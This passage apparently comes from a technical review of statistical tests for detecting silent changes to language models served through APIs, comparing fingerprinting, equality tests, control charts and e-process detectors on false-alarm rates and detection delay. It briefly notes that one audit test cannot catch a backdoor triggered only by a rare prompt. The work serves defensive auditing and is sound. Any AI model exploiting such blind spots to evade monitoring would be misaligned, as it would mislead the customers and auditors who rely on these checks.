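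In the field they again set the limit by hand, at 0.5. They checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and reported a change if the average distance stayed below the limit for at least four days and then above it for at least four. Sampling noise alone would almost never produce this pattern, but the rule is slow and can miss small updates. If an update breaks a perfect tie so that only one of the two tokens remains, the distance is exactly 0.5. With slightly uneven ties the average could fall on either side of the limit, so the rule is more reliable when an update brings in new tokens.

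A public record confirms one of the eight changes it found. On 29 January 2026, Together AI redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger one and announced this in its changelog. Chauvin points out that a customer who missed the announcement would have kept sending requests to the old name.

Neither of these methods works as designed on GPT-6 Astra, which doesn't offer log-probabilities or a custom temperature. The token-efficient test also fails when a model reasons before it answers and the API hides the reasoning, because the developer can't see the first token.

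### Model Equality Testing

Gao and colleagues designed Model Equality Testing to compare whole answers. Their statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy, depends on how similar the answers to the same prompt are within each sample and between the two samples:

discrepancy = average similarity of two old answers + average similarity of two new answers − 2 × average similarity of an old and a new answer

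Similarity is the count of matching positions described earlier. If both samples come from the same distribution, the discrepancy is zero on average.

The standard test compares ten answers to each of 25 prompts from the API with the same number from the original model. A permutation test can set the threshold. An auditor with a copy of the original model can instead draw many pairs of samples from the copy, compute the discrepancy for each pair, and set the threshold at the value that 5% of the discrepancies exceed. Gao and colleagues did this with 1,000 simulated pairs. At the 5% level, the test detected compressed and watermarked models (altered so that their text is recognizable later) with a median probability of 77.4%, but the results varied greatly between models. It always detected an 8-bit version of Llama-3 70B, but detected an 8-bit version of Llama-3.1 8B only 8% of the time,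 barely above the 5% false-alarm rate.

Gao and colleagues report measured false-alarm rates, which the survey does not. When they compared each of eight models with itself at the 5% level, the test rejected between 4% and 7% of the time. For their audit of commercial endpoints, they used a 1% level and ran 16 such checks. The false-alarm rate was 0% to 2% in most of them, 4% in two and 10% in one. Setting a threshold from 1,000 simulations can throw the rate off by about a third, which is far too little to explain the 10%.

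As a second safeguard, Gao and colleagues repeated the test on ten samples in their audit and failed an endpoint only if at least half of the tests rejected it. If the repeats were independent and each had a 10% false-alarm rate, an endpoint serving the correct model would fail about 0.2% of the time. At the intended 1% rate, it would almost never fail. The audit's false-alarm rate is therefore much lower than the 1% level of each test.

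*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer test that needs only short answers. It audits resellers that may substitute a cheaper model for the one a customer pays for. The test asks five questions, each with a fixed set of possible answers, such as picking a number at random, because models differ in which options they choose most often. For each question, a chi-squared test compares 50 new answers with 1,000 stored reference answers, and the five p-values are then combined into one. In all 240 pairings of 16 current models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the average p-value was far lower when a different model answered than when the same model did.

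Such an audit costs between $0.003 and $0.048 for the four models whose cost Miao and colleagues analysed, or between $26 and $420 a year if run every hour. But the procedure isn't suitable for hourly use in its present form, because it raises any p-value below 0.0001 to that value, so the combined p-value can't be lower than 0.0001. A developer who wants at most a 5% chance of a false alarm in a year would need a significance level about 17 times lower for each audit.

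### Stability Monitor

Leshin and colleagues designed Stability Monitor for repeated checks. At each check, it sends 800 short requests from a fixed set of prompts and converts the answers to vectors, which together form what they call a fingerprint. It compares fingerprints using the energy distance, which is positive when answers from different fingerprints are farther apart than answers from the same one. The system sums this distance over the prompts and uses a permutation test to get a p-value for the difference between the new fingerprint and the baseline.

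It then uses e-values to combine all the p-values since the baseline into a running measure of evidence. An e-value is a number that averages at most 1 when nothing has changed, so a large one is evidence of change. Several weak signals can therefore add up to an alarm, which is probably why the system detected the small temperature change after 18 fingerprints. Leshin and colleagues describe the alarm threshold as predetermined but give neither its value nor the formula for combining the p-values, so a user can't work out the intended false-alarm rate.

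Each p-value is valid on its own, but an error in the shared baseline affects every comparison, as an unlucky reference sample does on a control chart. Suppose the test compares the means of two equally large, normally distributed samples at the 5% level. If the baseline mean is exactly right, the test rejects 0.6% of later samples, and if it is two standard errors off, the test rejects 22%. A method that treats these p-values as independent evidence would count the same baseline error repeatedly. A larger baseline reduces the problem. In the test by Miao and colleagues, the reference has 20 times as many answers as each new sample, so its error contributes less than 5% of the variance of the difference.

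A provider that spreads requests over different hardware can also violate exchangeability. If all 800 answers come from the servers in use at one hour, they resemble each other more than they resemble answers from another hour. The p-value will then be too small even if the provider's mix of servers stays the same over the month. This may partly explain why nearly every check of DeepInfra's endpoint reported a change, though the provider may really have been changing something.

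The validation experiments don't establish the false-alarm rate. In each one, Leshin and colleagues made one change and the monitor reported one. But they made the change after only a few hourly fingerprints, too few to reveal a rate of one false alarm a month. In actual use, at least one alarm was correct. The hosting company Parasail confirmed in December 2025 that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed.

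### Compared with the MEWMA chart

The table compares these methods with the MEWMA chart of 25 hourly probes described earlier. At GPT-4.1 prices and with 50-token answers, that chart would cost about as much as Model Equality Testing because both use the same number of prompts per hour.

| Method | What the developer needs | Cost of hourly monitoring for a year | What is known about false alarms |
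|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking, as in the survey | Log-probabilities | $0.14 | At most 0.86 a year per endpoint |
| Token-efficient test | Lowest temperature, visible first token | $2.20 | Not measured for the field rule |
| Model Equality Testing | Text, plus old answers or a copy of the model | $146 | About 4% to 7% per test at a nominal 5% |
| Stability Monitor | Text | 7 million short requests | Threshold not published |
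| MEWMA with bootstrap limit | Text | About $146 | Close to 0.001 per observation in simulations without language models |

Single-token methods cost little partly because they observe so little of the output. An update that only makes answers shorter may leave the first token unchanged, while a chart of answer lengths would detect it. A provider could also recognize a prompt as unusual as "x" and treat it differently. Providers can also stop allowing single-token requests, as OpenAI did in September 2025 when it began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter.

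The smallest lasting change a developer can reliably detect depends on how much past data the test uses, as well as on what she measures. Suppose she monitors one normally distributed measurement every hour at a pointwise false-alarm rate of 0.001. If she compares two adjacent windows of 24 observations, the measurement must shift by about 0.95 standard deviations for the expected difference to reach the limit, and the difference stays that large only briefly. With an EWMA at λ = 0.1, a shift of 0.75 standard deviations is enough. At λ = 0.01 and with a reference sample of 336 observations, a shift of about 0.3 is enough, and the average stays at its new level until she resets the chart.

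But log-probabilities are much less noisy than answer lengths, so the same update shifts them by far more standard deviations. Log-probability tracking can therefore detect tiny updates that a chart of answer lengths might miss, even though the chart has a longer memory.

The stated error rates also measure different things. A 5% level in a permutation test is the chance of a false alarm in one comparison of two samples. Wu and Apley's α is the marginal false-alarm rate at each point on a continuing chart. It allows for the error in a reused reference sample, whereas repeated permutation tests against one baseline do not. Neither figure is the chance of a false alarm within a year.

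A developer with access to log-probabilities could combine the two approaches by tracking those of a few common tokens on a MEWMA chart with a fixed reference. The bootstrap, corrected for correlation between hours, would then set the limit to target a stated false-alarm rate, replacing the hand-set limit of 12 standard deviations.

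## Can tests that stay valid at every look control false alarms better?

Newer tests directly bound the chance that a developer sees any false alarm while monitoring a model, however often she checks and whenever she stops. Xie considers these tests well suited to deployed language models, because people prompt the models repeatedly and use their outputs selectively. The tests use a running measure of evidence called an e-process. As before, figures without a named source are hand calculations.

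### A bet against "nothing has changed"

An e-process is like the balance of a gambler who bets against the claim that nothing has changed. Suppose a chatbot refuses 4% of a developer's prompts, and she worries that an update will raise this to 8%. She starts with a stake of 1. After each query, she multiplies the stake by the outcome's probability under an 8% refusal rate, divided by its probability under a 4% rate. A refusal doubles the stake (0.08/0.04), and an answer multiplies it by 0.958 (0.92/0.96).

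If the rate is still 4%, the game is fair because the average multiplier is 0.04 × 2 + 0.96 × 0.958, which is 1. The expected stake therefore stays at 1 whatever rule she uses to stop. Suppose she stops as soon as the stake reaches 20, and let *q* be the chance that this ever happens. The expected stake is then at least 20*q*. Since it can't exceed 1, *q* is at most 1/20. In general, the chance that the stake ever reaches 1/α is at most α, a result that Jean Ville published in 1939. In this example the true chance is about 4%, below the 5% bound, because the stake usually jumps past 20 instead of landing on it.

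After a change to 8%, the logarithm of the stake grows on average by 0.08 ln 2 + 0.92 ln 0.958 ≈ 0.0163 per query. If the betting starts at the change, the stake reaches 20 (α = 0.05) after about ln 20 / 0.0163 = 184 queries and 1,000 (α = 0.001) after about 424. Making a false alarm fifty times less likely therefore multiplies the delay by about 2.3.

### Two catches

The delay of 184 queries applies if she starts betting at the moment of the change, which she can't know in advance. While the rate is 4%, the logarithm of the stake falls by about 0.0131 per query, so after 1,000 queries a typical stake is about 0.000002. After the change, the stake takes about 806 queries to climb back to 1, so the alarm comes about 990 queries after the change instead of 184. If the change comes after 10,000 queries, the delay is about 8,200.

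The bet also depends on the 4%, which she has to estimate from a reference sample. If the unchanged rate is 5%, the average multiplier is 1.01 and the chance of a false alarm rises to about 27%. If the unchanged rate is above 5.8%, the stake grows in the long run and a false alarm is certain. With an unchanged rate of 5%, a reference sample of 336 answers would give an estimate of 4% or less about one time in five.

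A developer can bet against an upper confidence limit for the rate instead of the estimate. With 4% refusals in 1,000 reference answers, the 95% upper limit is about 5%. A bet on 8% against 5% is fair at 5% and unfavourable at any lower rate, so Ville's bound holds whenever the true rate is below the limit. The delay doubles to about 370 queries, and the total chance of a false alarm is up to 10% because the confidence limit may itself be too low.

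Dependence between outputs is a problem for these tests too. The observations don't have to be independent, but the chance of a refusal at each query, given everything that came before, must be at most 4%. If neighbouring outcomes have a correlation of 0.2, the chance of a refusal right after another is 23%, and the average multiplier for that query is 1.2.

### Starting a new bet at every query

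Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve the problem of the shrunken stake by starting a new bet at every query. Before each one, the developer adds a fresh stake of 1 to whatever she has left. If *L*_n is the multiplier for query *n*, her total is

*M*_n = *L*_n × (*M*_(n−1) + 1)

By query *n* she has put in *n* units of money, and in a fair game the expected total is also *n*. If she stops at an alarm, the expected total equals the expected number of queries up to that point. If the alarm goes off when the total reaches 1,000, the mean wait for a false alarm is therefore at least 1,000 queries. Shin and colleagues call such a process an e-detector. It guarantees an average run length of at least 1/α but does not keep the lifetime guarantee, since a false alarm will come eventually.

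In return, a long quiet period no longer delays detection. If refusals arrive evenly at the new rate of 8%, the bets placed after the change add up to 1,000 after about 175 queries. A single bet placed at the change would take 424 queries to reach 1,000. The restarted version is faster because it sums the bets placed on the first few dozen queries, which all grow at the same time.

A variant modelled on the CUSUM chart keeps only the largest stake. It is always slower than the sum at the same threshold, so Shin and colleagues recommend the sum when the developer can't calibrate the threshold on in-control data.

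They also describe how to keep the lifetime guarantee by dividing the initial stake of 1 among all possible starting times. The delay then grows with the logarithm of the time before the change. For example, the bet that starts at query *j* can get a share of 1/(*j*(*j* + 1)), which makes the shares add up to 1. With these shares and α = 0.05, the delay in the refusal example is about 1,060 queries if the change comes after 10,000 queries and 1,630 if it comes after a million, which is slow but much better than 8,200.

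E-detectors can also work without a model of how the data vary. Shin and colleagues tracked the point margins of the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team, assuming only that no margin exceeded 80 and that the average before the change was at most −1. With a guaranteed average run length of 1,000 games, the detector found the team's improvement in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned. A developer could monitor answer lengths the same way if the API caps them.

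### Comparing with the original model

One way to avoid estimating a baseline is to query the original model alongside the current one. Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, send each prompt to both and score the two answers from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity. A small neural network φ, trained on earlier batches, tries to tell the two sets of scores apart. If *b* is the original model's score and *b*′ the current model's, the multiplier is

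(1 + φ(*b*) − φ(*b*′)) / e^ε

With ε = 0, the game is fair if the two models' scores have the same distribution, whatever the network has learned. The tolerance ε allows for harmless differences. If the averages of φ differ by at most ε, the expected numerator is at most 1 + ε, which never exceeds e^ε, so the bettor still can't expect to gain. Richter and colleagues suggest setting ε by measuring a change the auditor would accept. Altering the sampling settings of Llama-3 8B, an open-weight model, gave a tolerance of 0.0038 for toxicity. Over 1,000 prompts, this tolerance divides the stake by about 45.

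To test detection, they fine-tuned three open-weight models to remove their safety training and saved ten altered versions of each. With no tolerance, α = 0.05 and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the Llama versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time. In a translation test with a tolerance of 0.0072, it nearly always distinguished Llama from a stronger translation model within 100 prompts.

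On unchanged models, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5% over 4,000 prompts. With only 24 runs per model, that means at most one false alarm for each, so Ville's inequality is better evidence for the rate than the experiment is. Richter and colleagues acknowledge that the test isn't designed to find highly isolated changes, such as a backdoor that only a rare prompt triggers.

A customer of a closed API can't query the old model after the provider replaces it. She would have to store its answers in advance and use each one only once, because the network learns from every answer it is given. A year of hourly rounds of 25 probes each would take 219,000 stored answers.

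### When the judge changes

Many developers use a second language model to score the outputs of the first. The provider of this judge can also update it silently, which changes the scores even though the monitored product is the same. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) distinguishes changes in the judge from changes in the product by using 200 fixed answers that people have already scored. After every fifth item in the stream, the current judge rescores one of these anchors, chosen at random. An e-process tests whether the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones has changed. Because the anchors never change, only a change in the judge can move the average gap.

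Li treats the baseline as exact because the judge scores every anchor before monitoring begins. This is correct if the judge always gives the same answer the same score, but if the score varies between requests, the baseline is again an estimate.

Li compared the e-process with two older methods on streams of 1,200 items, with 60 runs per condition. A rolling z-test, which Li describes as the industry default, repeated a 5% test at every new anchor score. For the other method, a Page–Hinkley detector (a relative of the CUSUM chart), Li calibrated the threshold on 60 unchanged streams for a false-alarm rate of 10%. The e-process had the same 10% limit. The subtle change was a real version update, from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which moved average scores by at most 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. In each cell, the first figure is for general assistant answers and the second is for summaries.

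| Method | False alarms on unchanged streams | Detected the version update | Detected a stricter scoring prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-process | 3%, 3% | 97%, 83% | 97%, 100% |
| Repeated z-test | 75%, 67% | 73%, 83% | 73%, 83% |
| Calibrated Page–Hinkley | 8%, 3% | 8%, 40% | 65%, 100% |

Repeated testing at 5% should produce a high false-alarm rate, as it did for the z-test. On the assistant answers, 16 of the z-test's 60 alarms came before the change. The calibrated Page–Hinkley detector stayed within its false-alarm limit but mostly missed the version update. The misses may partly reflect its tuning, since the detector subtracts a fixed allowance from each observation and can't reliably detect shifts smaller than that allowance.

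Detecting a change would also be harder for the e-process in long-term use. Here the change came after 300 items, when the judge had rescored only about 60 anchors, so the stake had little time to shrink. Even so, the median delay in detecting the version update was about 500 items, or 100 anchor scores.

Li runs a second e-process on the product's own scores and attributes the change to the judge if the anchor alarm comes before the product alarm or follows it within a set number of items. With a window of 300 items, this rule correctly traced the change to the stricter prompt in 110 of 120 runs on assistant answers and in all 120 on summaries. The rule works only if anchors are rescored often enough. With 50 anchors and one rescored every 20 items, an artificial change in the judge usually looked like a fault in the product.

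### Learning what to bet on

A developer who doesn't know what an update will change can let the bet adapt to the outputs. In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) train a classifier to distinguish past outputs before a suspected change from those after it. They score the next output with this classifier, subtract the average score of a calibration set collected before monitoring, and bet on the difference. The classifier can adapt without making the game unfair because they fix it before seeing the next output. They compute the total with Shin and colleagues' formula, which adds a fresh stake at each step.

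One of their tests used a real vendor update. A hospital system at the University of California, San Francisco, uses an AI scribe to draft clinical notes, and the vendor updated the scribe's model on 25 February 2026 without disclosing details. Zhou and colleagues built streams from rheumatology notes written in the 60 days before and after the update. The adaptive detectors found the change faster than detectors with a fixed score. One adaptive detector used a language model to propose yes/no questions, and the answers helped explain the change. In one stream, the share of drafts with unnecessary non-clinical information fell from 93% to 60%. The language model that answers the questions must itself stay unchanged, and Zhou and colleagues warn that its provider may silently switch versions.

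Their guarantee on the average run length holds only in the limit of a large calibration set. In simulations, 30 calibration examples were enough to keep the average run length above the target. But that average is taken over many calibration sets, and a developer has only one. About one set in six has an average score at least one standard error too low. With the bet size and score distribution from Zhou and colleagues' simulation, a set whose average score is exactly one standard error too low makes the total grow by about 1.4% per observation when nothing has changed. A detector with a target of 300 would then give a false alarm after about 120 observations. Other sets give very long waits, which pull the average up, as Gandy and Kvaløy found for control charts.

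### Ranking outputs instead of estimating a baseline

Conformal test martingales, another kind of e-process, need no estimate of the baseline. The developer scores each output for strangeness, then computes a p-value, the share of all scores so far that are at least as high as the newest (with ties broken at random). If the outputs are exchangeable, these p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. Their average is 0.5, so a multiplier of 1.5 − *p* averages 1, which makes it a fair bet that strange outputs will become more common. A p-value of 0.02 multiplies the stake by 1.48.

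An unrepresentative reference sample isn't a problem for this method, but the method has limited time to detect a change, because outputs from the updated model join the comparison set and eventually stop looking unusual.

A change in what customers ask also breaks exchangeability and can trigger an alarm. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this by weighting the earlier observations. If the share of medical prompts rises from 10% to 30%, as in the drug-recall example, each earlier medical prompt gets a weight of 3 and each general one a weight of 0.78. In practice, a classifier estimates the weights from the inputs. A second martingale monitors only the inputs. If the main one raises an alarm and the second doesn't, the likely cause is a change in how outputs depend on inputs. Zhou and colleagues describe this approach as complementary to their own, since weighted martingales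 adapt the description of normal behaviour while their method adapts the guess about what has changed.

On medical-expenditure data, the standard martingale raised unnecessary alarms after a harmless change in the inputs, but the weighted one did not. The weighted version's guarantee depends on accurate weights, so an alarm can also mean the classifier estimated them badly. A correction in the paper's fifth version adds the condition that a shift may depend on which observations came before but not on their order. To save computing time, the implementation stops adding to the comparison set once it starts to adapt, so the later p-values share that set's sampling error and are no longer strictly independent.

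Prinster and colleagues also measured how much a lifetime guarantee against false alarms slows detection. On three data sets, weighted martingales with at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm detected harmful changes after 116, 190 and 173 observations on average. Restarted versions with an average run length of at least 20,000 took 102, 156 and 143.

### Guarantee and delay compared with the MEWMA chart

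None of these studies compares an e-process with a MEWMA chart. Zhou and colleagues' fixed detectors are conformal martingales, and the detector in Li's study that is closest to a control chart is Page–Hinkley. A rough comparison is possible when a one-sided EWMA chart with λ = 0.01 monitors one normally distributed feature with a known mean, and an update raises that mean by half a standard deviation. The bets below are on a shift of exactly that size. The delay is the time until the chart's expected average, or the total from bets that grow at a steady rate, reaches the limit.

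| Method | False alarms | Delay (observations) |
|---|---|---|
| EWMA chart, α = 0.001 | Mean wait about 14,000 | 57 |
| E-detector, threshold 14,000 | Mean wait at least 14,000 | 59 |
| EWMA chart, limit of 3.86 standard deviations | About a 5% chance in a year of hourly checks | 79 |
| Initial stake divided equally over the year's 8,760 checks | At most a 5% chance in that year | 79 |
| Initial stake divided over all future checks | At most a 5% chance ever | 141, for a change halfway through the first year |

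At the same false-alarm rate, the two approaches detect changes about equally fast. An auditor with a one-year contract could have a proven limit on the chance of a false alarm with almost no added delay, whereas a guarantee for all time would slow detection considerably.

The e-detector does this well because its bet matches the size of the shift. If the real shift is a quarter of a standard deviation, the same bet has no average growth, while the expected EWMA crosses its limit for α = 0.001 after about 208 observations. Shin and colleagues recommend spreading the money over bets on several sizes. Splitting it equally among ten bets adds at most about 18 observations to the delay when one bet matches a shift of half a standard deviation, and at most about 74 when one matches a shift of a quarter. With several features, the developer also has to choose or learn a direction to bet on, whereas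 a MEWMA chart responds to shifts in every direction.

Control charts also have a proven lower bound on the average run length, the mean number of observations before a false alarm, but it is loose. *Statistical process control via p-values* (Nguyen and Wang, 2026) shows that if the chance of a false alarm is at most α at each check, the average run length is at least (1 + 1/α)/2, regardless of how the checks depend on each other. A MEWMA chart that keeps this chance at 0.001 is therefore guaranteed an average run length of at least about 500 observations. With two normal features and λ = 0.01, the actual average run length is about 11,000.

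Nguyen and Wang also smooth p-values, much as an EWMA does. Doubling a weighted average of p-values gives a valid p-value under any dependence, but this version is of little use for detecting small updates. An alarm at 0.001 needs an average p-value of at most 0.0005, and a shift of half a standard deviation only lowers the average from 0.5 to about 0.36. Their method allows other averages that give small p-values more influence.

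Their bound doubles to 1/α if the false-alarm rate is at most α at every check, given all the earlier data. Contrary to what Nguyen and Wang write, this condition generally fails when each p-value compares a new sample with one shared reference sample, because an unlucky reference sample raises the rate at every later check. If the new samples are independent, the wait for a false alarm, averaged over reference samples, is still at least 1/α checks, since the average of 1/rate can't be less than 1 divided by the average rate. But an auditor with an unlucky reference sample can have a much shorter wait, as with Wu and Apley's chart.
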